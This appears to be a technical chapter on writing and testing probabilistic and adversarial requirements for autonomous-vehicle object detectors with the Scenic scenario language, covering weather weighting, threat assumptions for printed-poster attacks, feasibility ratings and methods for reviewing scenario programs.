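He starts with a dispute much like the one over rain. A supplier promises that a system will correctly classify 90 per cent of pictures of cats and dogs in Germany. The system recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94 per cent, while another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86 per cent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the true figure is 90.7 per cent. Either tester could have reached that figure by weighting the results for cats and dogs in that ratio.

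An operational design domain has far too many combinations of conditions for anyone to list their probabilities by hand. Wiesbrock addresses this with a *probabilistically extended ontology*, or PEON. Whoever writes the ontology first divides the domain into categories, such as kinds of precipitation and bands of temperature, then gives each attribute a *marginal distribution*, which is the frequency of each value regardless of everything else. They also state the dependencies between attributes. A dependency can be a logical rule, such as no snow in warm weather, or a curve, such as temperature rising towards midday and falling again, with a setting for how loosely the values follow it.

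An algorithm then searches for a joint distribution that keeps all the marginals and matches the stated dependencies as closely as possible. The result is a *Bayesian network*, a graph in which the probabilities of each attribute depend on the attributes that point to it. Engineers can write Bayesian networks directly, but must then maintain a table of conditional probabilities for every attribute, and adding one category can change many tables.

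A Scenic `require` statement that rules out snow in warm weather would make snow rarer overall, just as the limit on distance made rain rarer. Wiesbrock's method keeps the marginals fixed, so it moves the snow to cold weather instead. A Scenic author can get the same result by working out the joint probabilities first and entering them in a single `Discrete` expression.

The method still has to pick one joint distribution out of many. In the example with 20 per cent rain and 25 per cent darkness, it would return a single figure for rain at night without showing that the marginals allow anything from 0 to 20 per cent. Someone also has to choose the shape of each curve and how much noise to add. Wiesbrock built an example model for automatic trains that covers weather, track, signals and crossing roads. He used uniform distributions where he had no data, such as for the movements of cars. A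 research project used a rudimentary version of the model to generate tests for a railway object detector, but Wiesbrock leaves a detailed comparison with conventional testing for later work.

Wiesbrock suggests using a PEON as a requirements document. The customer would specify which objects and conditions occur and how often, and set a target such as 90 per cent accuracy. The tester would then draw test cases from the PEON. `stopped_car.scenic` has a very similar role in the requirement, but a PEON is a diagram with frequencies written on it, which a customer who doesn't program can read and correct.

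The customer may correct the frequencies after testing has begun. Wiesbrock points out that testers can then reweight the old results instead of repeating the tests, as long as they have tested every category. However, the reweighted average can be much less precise. A test of 598 scenes with the supplier's weights includes about 30 in rain at night. Under the customer's weights, one miss among those 30 would add 0.5 per cent to the average, which is the entire allowance.

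### Separate limits for each condition

When the parties cannot agree on weights, they can apply the limit to each condition separately. The detector in the example then fails whatever the weights, because it misses 4 per cent of cars in rain at night. A detector that meets the 0.5 per cent limit in all three conditions also meets it for any mixture of them.

Separate limits also prevent good results for one group from offsetting bad results for another. Wiesbrock gives the example of a train that must not miss a person on the track more than once in 100 million cases. If it misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million, the average for groups of equal size is about one in 100 million. The system then roughly meets the requirement as written, although it misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often as light-skinned people. He argues that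 the limit has to hold for each group.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, applied a similar idea to a network that guides aircraft along taxiways. The network estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of bright images but only 53.87 per cent of dark ones. They modelled its errors separately for each lighting condition. They then derived rules that bound the probability of failure for any sequence of bright and dark stretches, so the analysis needs no estimate of how often the light changes.

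Separate limits require more test scenes. Three failure-free tests of 598 scenes each take 1,794 scenes, and a detector that misses only 0.1 per cent of cars in every condition has a 17 per cent chance of passing all three. The parties also have to agree on the conditions. "Rain at night" covers both drizzle and downpours, so its miss rate still depends on how much weight each is given, and dividing the category further makes the requirement stricter. The parties could allow a higher miss rate in rain at night because it is rare, but then they would be arguing about its frequency again.

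### Ranges of weights

The parties may find it easier to agree on ranges. Suppose both accept that rain at night makes up 4 to 6 per cent of encounters and rain by day 12 to 20 per cent, with clear weather as the remainder. The worst case gives as much weight as possible to the conditions with the highest miss rates:

0.06 × 4% + 0.20 × 0.5% + 0.74 × 0.2% = 0.488%

The detector meets the limit for every set of weights within these ranges, so the parties don't need to agree on a single set. With wider ranges, this approach favours the more pessimistic party. If the weight for rain at night could be anywhere from 5 to 15 per cent and the weight for rain by day from 15 to 25 per cent, the worst case is the customer's original 0.845 per cent.

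These calculations use true miss rates, but a real test would have to use an upper confidence bound for each condition, with all the bounds holding together at the agreed confidence level. When there are many conditions and constraints, *linear programming*, a standard optimisation method, can find the worst weights. Watson and colleagues use it to find the worst distribution of an aircraft's starting position.

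*Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021) states the general problem in one line:

for every *p* in *P*, ψ(*f*(*p*)) ≤ 0

Here *P* is a set of input distributions, *f*(*p*) is the distribution of a network's outputs when its inputs follow *p*, and ψ is a score that must not be positive. For the stopped car, ψ would be the miss rate minus 0.5 per cent.

Proving such a statement for a network is much harder than estimating it from tests. In *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026) present a method that starts from ranges for the marginal distributions of the inputs and for the dependence between them. It propagates both through the network layer by layer, and its final bounds hold for every distribution that fits the ranges. It could therefore handle uncertainty about how often rain and darkness coincide.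 But the computation grows exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer, and Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues have not yet implemented the method, so it is far from being usable on networks that process camera images.

Worst-case bounds can also become too loose to use. *Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty* (2026) bounds the probability of entering an unsafe region when an engineer knows only some averages of the uncertain quantities. In one example, allowing for small errors in those averages raised the bound to about 0.91. The true probability may be far lower, but a safety assessor could not accept the system based on that bound.

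### Requiring the property everywhere

The parties can also avoid arguing about probabilities by adopting the worst-case reading from the previous section. That reading depends only on which scenarios the program can generate (its support), so it works for modeling attacks, which have no natural frequency.

This reading gives testers a reason to look between the usual test conditions. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) checks a steering network against every strength of a disturbance, from none up to the full condition in the rendered test images. For a network trained in clear weather, the worst strength was 0.41 for fog and 0.60 for low sun. The steering error was outside its permitted limits at both strengths, and a tester who tried only clear weather and the full condition would have missed these worst cases. On the Town04 motorway, however, no intermediate strength was worse than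 the full condition in any of the six test cases.

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, objected that robustness everywhere is too strong a requirement for practical networks. They observed that real inputs come from distributions that no adversary controls, so they proposed requiring robustness with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The detector in the example would fail the stricter requirement even in clear weather, where it misses one car in 500.

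A Scenic program can combine these approaches. An author could leave the disputed weather to an external sampler with `VerifaiOptions`, the counterpart of `VerifaiRange` for lists, and keep agreed probabilities for the gap and the car model. The requirement would then limit the miss rate in each kind of weather. Scenic obtains the external values first and then draws everything else as usual. The tester would have to count misses separately for each kind of weather, because the default external sampler covers the options evenly and an overall average would therefore weight them equally.

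## Writing the attacker into the program

Rain has a frequency, even if the supplier and the customer disagree about it, but an attacker's choice does not.

Suppose somebody can hang a poster on the back of the stopped car in any of 100 positions. In 99 of them the detector misses the car in 0.1 per cent of scenes, and in the remaining one it misses the car in 40 per cent. If the program draws the position at random, the overall miss rate is

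(99 × 0.1% + 1 × 40%) / 100 = 0.499%

This is just within the 0.5 per cent limit. But an attacker who has found the bad position will hang the poster there, and the detector will then miss two cars in five.

The average also depends on positions that no attacker would use. If the author lists 1,000 positions and the extra 900 also have a miss rate of 0.1 per cent, the average falls to 0.14 per cent, although the attacker can do just as much damage. The detector's chance of passing 598 random tests without a miss rises from 5 to 43 per cent.

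Some risk analysts do assign probabilities to attacks. *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models* (Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues, 2020) weights every scenario, including adversarial ones, by its likelihood and combines the weights with the estimated damage. This can help a company decide how much to spend on a defence. If one stopped car in 10,000 carried a poster in the bad position, posters would add only about 0.004 percentage points to the miss rate. But that frequency is a guess about what people intend to do, and it could be badly wrong a week after somebody published the position.

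### Chance for the weather, every case for the attacker

A requirement can leave natural conditions to chance and still cover everything the attacker might do. Let *A* be the set of choices open to the attacker, *a* one of those choices, and *s* a scene in which the program has drawn everything else. The requirement is then

for every *a* in *A*, Pr[φ(*s*, *a*)] ≥ *p*

Here φ(*s*, *a*) means that the detector finds the car in scene *s* when the attacker has chosen *a*. The probability covers only the natural conditions. If *p* is 99.5 per cent, the detector in the example fails the requirement because it finds the car only 60 per cent of the time at the bad position.

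This form needs many more tests. To show that a detector meets it at 95 per cent confidence, a tester could run 598 tests at each of the 100 positions, or 59,800 in all, and require no misses. The tester doesn't need a higher confidence level for each position, because a detector that exceeds the limit at even one position has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the tests there. But a detector that misses only 0.1 per cent of cars at every position has practically no chance of passing overall. Allowing up to 9 misses in about 3,140 tests at each position raises that chance to 86 per cent and the total to about 314,000 tests.

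The tools for statistical guarantees also need some adaptation. Vin and colleagues model the environment as a single random variable defined by the Scenic program, and they don't represent an attacker's choice separately. To use ScenicProver for a mixed requirement, a tester therefore has to run a separate analysis for each position the attacker could choose.

### Who moves first

The formula above assumes that the attacker chooses before the random parts of the scenario are determined. This assumption is right for a printed poster, which is on the car before the camera comes near.

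When a program includes both random and adversarial choices, their order matters. *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (Zilberstein, Kozen and colleagues, 2024) gives one version of a simple example, in which a program flips a fair coin and an adversary tries to match it. The two match with probability one half if the adversary chooses first, but the adversary can make them match every time if it chooses after the coin lands. Researchers call the adversary's choice *demonic* and, according to *Correctness by construction for probabilistic programs* (2020), usually treat it as a worst case.

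An attacker with a projector or a screen can wait for the coin to land. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on vehicle cameras, separate static attacks, such as stickers and printed images, from dynamic ones, in which the attacker projects or displays an image and can adjust it to the situation. *DynamicPAE* (2024) presents a method that generates patterns to suit the scene in real time, and includes tests on images from CARLA. For an attacker who sees the whole scene before acting, the requirement becomes

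Pr[φ(*s*, *a*) for every *a* in *A*] ≥ *p*

The requirement is stricter if the attacker can choose a pattern after seeing the conditions. Suppose the attacker has 100 patterns, each of which hides the car only in a different 0.4 per cent of natural conditions, with no overlap, for example when the sun is at a particular angle. A single printed pattern makes the detector miss 0.4 per cent of cars, which is within the limit. A screen that always shows the pattern that works in the current conditions raises the miss rate to 40 per cent.

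Many attackers fall between these two cases. An attacker with a poster can't know how far away the camera will be when it takes a picture, but can wait for a rainy night. The detector in the previous section missed 4 per cent of cars in rain at night, even without a poster. An attacker who waits for such a night has in effect chosen the weather, so the weather belongs in *a*, and how often it rains at night no longer matters.

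`stopped_car.scenic` samples the stopped car's model, lane and offset from the centre at random. If the attacker parks the car, the attacker chooses all three. The distance between the camera and the car can stay random, because an approaching camera passes through every distance.

### What a threat assumption has to state

A threat assumption has to specify what the attacker can do and when. Suppose the customer is worried about a passer-by who hangs a poster on the stopped car after it has broken down.

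| Item | Threat assumption for the stopped car |
|---|---|
| Object and surface | A flat poster on matt paper, attached to the rear bodywork |
| Size | 60 cm wide and 40 cm high |
| Placement | Any of 100 positions, in a grid of 10 columns and 10 rows |
| Number | One poster on one car |
| Timing | In place before the camera approaches, and unchanged afterwards |
| Knowledge | The attacker has a copy of the detector and can try patterns on it, but does not choose the weather, the lane or the gap |
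| Conspicuousness | Any printed pattern, however odd it looks |

Leaving out an item changes the attack. Without a size limit, the poster could cover the whole car, and no detector could fairly be blamed for missing the car. Without a set number of posters, an attacker could put up a second one on a nearby wall.

Some evaluations allow the attacker's pattern to be conspicuous, while others require it to be hard to notice. According to *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), an evaluation for the American defence research agency DARPA put no limit on the pattern because the patch took up only a small part of the scene. The same paper tests patterns that a person would not notice, using a small limit on how much each pixel can differ from an ordinary surface. That limit works better here than it did for rain because it applies to one printed surface and not to the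 whole picture. The stopped-car assumption allows any pattern, on the view that few drivers would stop to remove a strange poster.

One number for the attacker's effort probably can't replace the whole list. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, tried to measure risk for machine-learning models in autonomous vehicles and concluded that no single value can represent this effort. They use four values, which an analyst has to interpret one by one.

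The table also makes *A* too large to test, because there are only 100 positions but far too many possible printed patterns to try. The parties have to agree on a procedure instead. They could give an independent laboratory a copy of the detector and two weeks to submit its ten most damaging combinations of pattern and position, and require the detector to meet the limit for each. That takes 5,980 tests if the parties allow no misses. This is a weaker claim than the formula because it covers only the choices the laboratory found, and a better-funded laboratory might find a worse one. The requirement should therefore state the time, the computing budget and the laboratory's access to the detector.

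### What Scenic can express

The following lines add the poster to `stopped_car.scenic`:

```
col = VerifaiDiscreteRange(0, 9)
row = VerifaiDiscreteRange(0, 9)
spot = (0.1 * col - 0.45, -0.02, 0.05 * row - 0.2)
poster = new Poster at (back of lead) offset by spot,
    facing lead.heading
param posterPattern = VerifaiOptions(['p01', 'p02', 'p03'])
```

Scenic can express the geometry directly. The program places one poster 2 centimetres behind the stopped car, at one of 100 points spaced 10 centimetres apart across the car and 5 centimetres apart vertically. The poster's size would go in the definition of `Poster`, which somebody would have to add to the world library.

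The author also has to check that the poster sits against the bodywork. Scenic places the poster using the default car length of 4.5 metres. If the simulator then loads a model 3.8 metres long, the poster hangs in the air about 37 centimetres behind the car. An interface that attaches the poster to the car model would avoid this.

The column, row and pattern are *external parameters*, Scenic's term for values left to an external sampler, like the disputed weather in the previous section. Fremont and colleagues point out that these parameters need not have a fixed distribution, so the author can specify what the attacker may choose without inventing a frequency for each choice. Scenic obtains their values before drawing any others, which is the right order for a printed poster. Scenic's documentation mentions a way for an external sampler to use values that Scenic has already drawn, but the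 author would have to write that sampler. OpenSCENARIO offers something similar. ASAM's *9.1 Parameters* explains that a scenario designer can declare parameters, constrain their values and let external applications choose the concrete ones.

Using external parameters does not make an ordinary test a worst-case test. With the default sampler, the average is again 0.499 per cent. Counting misses by position would at least reveal the problem, because about four in five would come from the one bad position. Rejected scenes also distort the results. When a scene breaks a constraint, Scenic draws new values from the external sampler, so positions that often break constraints get fewer tests. For the acceptance test, the tester should replace `col`, `row` and the pattern with fixed values and run the program separately for each combination.

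To model a screen that reacts to traffic, the author needs a behaviour, which can read the distance to the camera car while the simulation runs. The behaviour might change the picture when the car comes within 30 metres, and the author could make that distance an external parameter. The program then covers every attacker who follows this rule, whatever their switching distance, but the second formula requires it to cover every possible way of reacting.

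### What Scenic leaves to the renderer

Scenic passes `posterPattern` to the simulator without interpreting it, as it does with the weather. The simulator's interface has to find the image file and apply it to the poster. CARLA can do this. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) loads patterns into the running simulation through an interface for surface textures, and CARLA then drives the car through the altered scene.

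According to *ALLUDE* (2026), a system for testing such attacks, earlier tests usually rendered a plain coloured rectangle where the patch should be and then pasted the pattern over it. An error of a couple of pixels can make the pasted patch look very different from one frame to the next, whereas a real poster looks consistent as the camera moves. The pasted pattern also isn't lit by the scene. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* notes that in CARLA's renderer, the weather and nearby objects change how a patch looks. A requirement about posters in rain should therefore specify that the simulator renders the poster as part of the scene.

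Some attacks depend on the camera's hardware. Kühr and colleagues describe attacks that use controlled light against sensors that read out an image line by line. If the simulated camera captures each frame all at once, no Scenic program can test such an attack, even one that specifies a light source with exactly the right position and timing.

### How widely one patch works

The miss rate for a printed poster depends on how many of the program's scenes it works in. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) measure this for patches in reconstructions of real places. They photograph a place from many positions, build a three-dimensional model from the pictures, attach a patch to an object in the model, and render the result from new positions. The attacker cannot adapt the patch from one rendering to the next.

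They call the conditions in which a patch succeeds its *operational envelope*:

*E* = {θ ∈ Θ | *S*(θ) = 1}

θ is one viewing condition, made up of the camera's direction, its position relative to the object and its lens settings. Θ is the set of conditions under study, and *S*(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds there.

For the stopped car, the miss rate due to a poster is the probability that the program draws a scene inside the poster's envelope. If we ignore the lane constraint, a poster that hides the car in any weather, but only at gaps between 10 and 12 metres, works in 5 per cent of scenes. The 0.5 per cent limit would allow an envelope no more than 20 centimetres deep.

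Yuan and Zhang checked their method with real printed patches on seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, with about 305 photographs of each. They estimated the camera's position for every photograph and rendered the same view in the model. The patches fooled an image classifier in 45.26 per cent of the photographs and 45.96 per cent of the renderings, which Yuan and Zhang report as 99.30 per cent agreement. With a simpler method, which warps the patch as a flat picture and pastes it on, the patches fooled the classifier 51.72 per cent of the time, or 93.54 per cent agreement.

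These agreement figures compare overall success rates, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The breakdown by distance and angle is more informative. At less than a metre and an angle of 45 degrees or more, the real patches worked in only 0.19 per cent of views. The flat method predicted success in 59.85 per cent of these views, and AdvScene in none. But AdvScene overestimated the patches' success at 3 metres or more. Seen nearly head-on at that distance, they worked in 24.70 per cent of photographs and 42.17 per cent of AdvScene's renderings. The flat method's figure of 13.89 per cent was closer, but underestimating an attack is worse than overestimating it in a safety test.

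Every scene in the stopped-car program has a gap of at least 10 metres, so AdvScene's headline figure is weak evidence of how well AdvScene would predict a poster's effect in those scenes. Yuan and Zhang base their main conclusions on short and medium distances, where the match was best.

They then tested patches in 59 reconstructed scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs, using 2,457 views of each scene. Success was usually highest near the view the patch was made for, and often fell sharply as the camera turned or moved away. Larger patches worked better but failed at similar angles and distances. In the driving scenes the envelopes were lopsided, because vehicles pass a roadside sign on one side only. The envelopes also differed between two detectors tested on the same views, so a supplier who changes the detector can't reuse the old results.

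The collapse is reassuring if the camera encounters the patch by chance, but an attacker who can choose the site may be able to pick a road where traffic has to pass through the envelope. Yuan and Zhang also leave out changes in weather and lighting, motion blur, screens and three-dimensional objects, so a tester would still need a simulator such as CARLA to test posters in the rain.

### Ratings of how feasible an attack is

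Security analysts can already compare attackers using a method in ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard. It adds up scores for the time an attack takes and the expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment it requires. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) lists the standard's example values. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

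An analyst might score the poster attack 4 for up to a month's work, 6 for an expert, 11 for strictly confidential knowledge of the detector, 1 for an easy opportunity and 0 for standard equipment. The total is 22, so the attack's feasibility is low. If somebody then publishes a pattern that works, the next attacker needs only a printer. The first three scores drop to 0, and the feasibility becomes high.

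Published analyses contain changes this large. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026), an attack's score falls from 21 to 8 when it no longer requires knowledge of the vehicle, which raises its feasibility by two bands. Breier and Hou found that one type of hardware attack could receive any of the four ratings, depending on what attackers already knew and who had access to the component. They also show that the standard's two other example methods rate every attack that needs physical access as very low, regardless of the component's design.

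Kühr and colleagues rated the risk of camera attacks from 1 to 5 by combining feasibility with impact. Of six attacks that used printed images, stickers or solid objects, they rated four as low risk and two as medium, largely because the attacker needed inside knowledge of the system. Of three that projected or displayed images, they gave two the highest level because these needed no such knowledge, so on these ratings a customer should be more concerned about projected images than printed ones.

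A feasibility rating can help the parties decide which attackers to include, but it can't replace a threat assumption. Two posters of different sizes could receive the same rating, so a tester could not build a scene from the rating alone. The closest the standards come to a pass criterion is *targeted attack feasibility*, in the forthcoming ISO/SAE PAS 8475. Breier and Hou describe it as the feasibility rating that an attack should have once the manufacturer has added defences.

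### Languages for describing attacks

Most attack description languages are for computer networks. *An Agnostic Domain Specific Language for Implementing Attacks* (Wolschke, Marksteiner and colleagues, 2021) describes ALIA, which was designed for testing vehicles. An ALIA script is a sequence of actions, such as scanning for an open connection and then exploiting it. Each action can have a precondition, which must hold before the action runs, and a postcondition, which shows whether it worked. ALIA includes commands for the data links inside a car, but its published description includes none for surfaces, viewing angles or light.

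It keeps details of the vehicle under test in a separate database, so a tester can run the same attack script on another vehicle. A similar separation would be useful for posters. In a Scenic program, the threat assumption could go in its own file, which the parties import into each scenario and review separately.

Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack*, come closer to what a perception requirement needs. They identify 15 ways an automatic braking system could become dangerous, such as failing to brake because a sensor has failed, and link these to 11 types of sensor attack, which gives 102 attack scenarios. At this stage a scenario is only a sentence, such as "the camera fails to detect a pedestrian because of an adversarial patch". They specify the attacker's position and signal strength only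 when they place the attack in a particular driving scenario, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind parked vehicles. A single Scenic program with external parameters can contain both the attack and the driving scenario.

### Attacks that nobody listed

Any written set of attacks will leave out those that nobody has thought of yet, and attackers have good reason to look for them. A supplier could then meet the requirement with a detector that fails against the first new attack. The 2021 list by Shimizu and colleagues gives some support to this objection, because its only camera attacks were adversarial patches, whereas the 2024 survey by Kühr and colleagues also covers lasers, projectors, sound and electromagnetic interference. Catalogues don't solve the problem, since they only contain attacks that somebody has already described. This applies to CAPEC, the public catalogue of attack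 patterns from which *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) derives feasibility ratings.

An author can reduce the problem by describing what the attacker can do instead of listing known tricks. The poster assumption allows any printed pattern of a certain size, so it includes patterns that nobody has designed yet. If a researcher later publishes a new one, the requirement already covers it, and a detector that it defeats has failed. The supplier then has to repeat the test with the new pattern. The assumption doesn't cover projectors, so the customer would have to ask for an amendment to include them. Without a written set of allowed attacks, the parties couldn't tell these two cases apart.

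This doesn't protect anyone from the projector in the meantime, so a carmaker also needs defences that don't depend on knowing the attack, such as a second type of sensor. In one of Shimizu and colleagues' simulations, a jammed radar detected a pedestrian too late for the car to avoid a crash, but the car stopped in time when they combined the radar with a camera.

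## Checking that the program says what its author meant

Scenic reports an error if a program sets the same property twice, but it will run a program with the wrong range or a forgotten angle. A detector may then pass or fail on scenes the author did not intend, so someone else has to review the program. The reviewer can start by comparing it with the author's English description, but if they differ, the description may be wrong.

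### A published range that changed

Fremont and colleagues tested a simulated car that turns right at a junction while another car runs a red light. Their program randomly chose the junction, the crossing car's speed, and the distance between the two cars at which the test car's light turns green. The test car had to stay more than 5 metres from the other car. In 2,000 simulations on each of two maps, it failed about 21 per cent of the time on one and 17 per cent on the other, mostly when the light changed with the cars 15 to 25 metres apart.

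An early version of the paper gives the range of that distance as 10 to 20 metres. This can't be right, because half of the band where most failures occurred lies outside that range. The journal version gives 10 to 30 metres, and its plots cover the same range. Both versions report the same number of simulations and the same failure rates, so the program almost certainly drew from 10 to 30 metres all along, and the mistake was in the description.

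Anyone who rebuilt the test from the early description would never have tried a distance above 20 metres, and might not have noticed the omission from the failure rate. Distances of 15 to 20 metres make up half of the shorter range and distances of 15 to 25 metres make up half of the longer one, so if failures are equally common between 15 and 25 metres, the two programs fail about equally often. Readers could spot the error only because the paper also included results that contradicted the description. When two parties sign a requirement, they usually have no results to compare it with.

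### A mistake to look for

Suppose the customer points out that cars seldom break down neatly. The parties agree that the stopped car may stand at an angle of up to 30 degrees to the lane, in either direction, and the author edits the statement that creates it:

```
lead = new Car offset by (side, gap), facing roadDirection,
    with roadDeviation Range(-30, 30) deg,
    with blueprint Uniform('vehicle.tesla.model3',
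        'vehicle.mini.cooper_s', 'vehicle.nissan.patrol')
```

This program runs, but every stopped car it generates is exactly parallel to its lane, even though the code reads as if it allows the agreed deviation of up to 30 degrees from the direction of the road.

The missing angles could change a test result. In an experiment by Fremont and colleagues, a network detected three cars in a picture of one car, seen from behind at a slight angle. The researchers generated sets of 150 variations on that picture. The network's precision was 58.9 per cent when the car could be anywhere but kept the same apparent angle to the camera, and 67.5 per cent when the angle varied as well.

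### Expanding the defaults

The reviewer should first list every property that the program leaves to the world library and check how the library uses each one. Scenic's driving library uses `roadDeviation` only to compute a vehicle's default heading, which is the direction of the road plus `roadDeviation`. `facing roadDirection` replaces that default, so the 30 degrees in the `roadDeviation` line have no effect. The correct version removes that line and uses `facing Range(-30, 30) deg relative to roadDirection`.

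Defaults differ between types of object and between libraries. In Scenic's library for CARLA, cars face along the road, but loose objects such as traffic cones face in a random direction. In Scenic's original library for Grand Theft Auto V, a car's default viewing distance is 30 metres, and every other car has to be visible from the camera car. A version of the stopped-car program for that game would lose nearly half its range of gaps because of the 30-metre limit, which would not appear in the program's code.

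Sometimes it is hard to tell from the library code which default applies. The general driving library draws a car's colour from statistics on popular colours, but Scenic's code for CARLA objects sets the colour to `None`, and a CARLA car inherits from both. Given the order of inheritance, the colour should come from the statistics. Generating a few scenes and checking the colours is quicker than working through the inheritance rule, and Scenic can print a generated scene as code.

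### Listing what varies and what doesn't

The reviewer can now sort the variables by how the program treats them. For the edited program, the list looks like this:

| Status | Variables |
|---|---|
| Random, set in the program | Gap, sideways offset, time of day, rain, lane, position along the lane, model of the stopped car |
| Random, inherited from the library | Colours of both cars |
| Random, but with no effect | `roadDeviation` |
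| Fixed | Angle of the stopped car (zero), model of the camera car, both cars stationary |
| Absent | Other traffic, pedestrians, warning triangles, open doors, dirt on the lens |

A random variable with no effect is nearly always a mistake. The row of fixed variables also helps customers who don't program. For example, a customer who asked for cars at an angle can see from the row that the angle is zero.

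The last row takes more imagination because nothing in the program's text points to it. The reviewer could go through the classes in the world library and check whether the program uses each one. For example, Scenic's CARLA library has classes for traffic warnings and debris, either of which could plausibly lie near a broken-down car. At this stage the reviewer only needs to record that they are absent, because whether the requirement needs them is a question about coverage.

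### Looking at scenes

The reviewer should then generate some scenes and look at them. Scenic's `show` function draws a schematic of a scene for debugging, which lets the reviewer check positions and angles quickly. The reviewer also needs rendered images to see the weather and the real shapes of the cars.

Ten schematics are enough to expose the planted mistake. If the angle varied evenly between −30 and 30 degrees, a stopped car would be within 3 degrees of its lane's direction one time in ten, and ten such cars in a row would have a chance of one in ten billion. But each picture of a car parked straight in its lane looks normal, and the program fails to generate the strange scenes, so a reviewer who looks only for those will miss the mistake. It helps to go through the list of variables and check whether each one varies as much as it should across the pictures.

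Reviewers need to look at more scenes to check rare conditions. Hard rain at sunset has a probability of 2 per cent in this program, so a reviewer who looks at 20 scenes has a 33 per cent chance of seeing it. A 95 per cent chance requires 149 scenes, so the reviewer may prefer to plot the values instead.

### Plotting variables alone and in pairs

A histogram of each variable shows its marginal distribution. With 1,000 scenes, the reviewer can estimate the frequency of a condition that should occur 30 per cent of the time to within about three percentage points. This is precise enough to catch the much larger shortage of rain that a limit on distance caused in the earlier program.

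The reviewer's plots should show quantities measured from the finished scene, not the variables that the author typed. In the edited program, a histogram of `roadDeviation` shows the intended even spread from −30 to 30 degrees, but a histogram of the angle between the car and its lane has a single spike at zero.

Some mistakes appear only when the reviewer plots two variables against each other. If two cars share one random angle, as in the `wiggle` example, each car's histogram is correct, but a scatter plot of the two angles is a straight diagonal line. In the stopped-car program, a plot of lane length against gap has an empty corner where long gaps don't fit on short lanes. Once the angle works, nine of the random quantities should affect the picture, and their 36 pairs are few enough to check by eye.

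Pairs can still hide a problem that involves three variables. Suppose someone adds this line:

```
require not (rain == 'HardRain' and time == 'Sunset' and gap > 45)
```

The new line removes one draw in 400 if the lane constraint has no effect. Without the line, a sample of 1,000 scenes would normally contain two or three of the scenes it removes, but about 8 per cent of samples would contain none, so their absence would not make any plot look wrong. The detector described earlier missed cars only under exactly these conditions, so with the line added it would never fail on the program's scenes.

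### Recording which constraints reject scenes

A log of rejections does reveal this line. Scenic's `generate` function returns each scene with the number of attempts it took. If 1,000 scenes took 1,250 attempts, the rejection rate is 20 per cent. To find the responsible constraint, the reviewer can use the `--verbosity` option, which prints the reason for each rejection, or `--pdb-on-reject`, which opens a debugger at a rejection, as Scenic's guide for developers explains.

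The rejection rate also limits how far the constraints can distort the probabilities. If they reject a fraction *r* of draws, they can't change the probability of any condition by more than *r*:

|Pr[*C* after the constraints] − Pr[*C* before]| ≤ *r*

The constraint in the rain program rejected 20 per cent of draws and lowered the share of rain by 17.5 percentage points. The constraint that keeps the stopped car in the lane rejects 30 per cent of draws on a straight lane 100 metres long and reduces the average gap from 30 to about 28 metres. It rejects 1.5 per cent on a lane two kilometres long.

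The requirement allows the detector to miss only 0.5 per cent of cars, so a rejection rate of 1.5 per cent could determine whether the detector passes if all the rejected scenes were difficult ones. The reviewer should therefore compare the rejection rate with the permitted miss rate. The recorded rejection rate can also be too low, because Scenic does not count the positions it prunes as attempts.

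When a scenario includes moving cars, the log should also cover rejected simulations, since some of them may contain crashes. According to Scenic's *Command-Line Options*, `--count` sets the number of successful simulations and doesn't include rejected ones, so the test script has to record the rejected ones separately.

### Planting errors to test the review

A reviewer who finds nothing may have a good program or a bad method. One way to tell the difference is for the author to put known errors into a copy of the program and see whether the reviewer finds them. The following changes would suit the stopped-car program, once the author has corrected the angle:

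| Planted change | What the program then generates | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| `facing roadDirection`, with the angle in `roadDeviation` | Stopped cars parallel to the lane | Expanded defaults, histogram of angles |
| `Range(-30, 30)` without `deg` | Cars facing in almost every direction, because Scenic measures angles in radians | Pictures of scenes |
| No `param weather` line | All of CARLA's weather presets, equally often | Expanded defaults |
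| `side = Range(0, 1.5)` | Stopped cars on one side of the lane only | Histogram of offsets |
| The `require` line about hard rain at sunset | No distant cars in those conditions | Log of rejections |

Finding every one of a handful of planted errors is only modest evidence of a reviewer's ability. Under the formula for failure-free tests, a reviewer who finds five out of five has shown, at 95 per cent confidence, an ability to find at least 55 per cent of such errors. Ten out of ten raises this to 74 per cent. These figures also assume that real errors resemble the planted ones. An author is unlikely to plant a misunderstanding that they share with the reviewer, so it would be better if a third person chose the errors.

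### Programs written by language models

Language models can draft a Scenic program from a paragraph of English, so the person responsible for a program may not have written any of it. Researchers usually report first whether such programs run, because a computer can check that. It is harder to measure whether a program means the same as the description.

ScenicNL (2024) turns police crash reports into Scenic programs by using a chain of prompts and feeding the compiler's error messages back to the language model. Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026), in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, credit it with better syntax but note that its programs are not always consistent with the reports. Compiler feedback can't fix this because the compiler doesn't check the program against the report.

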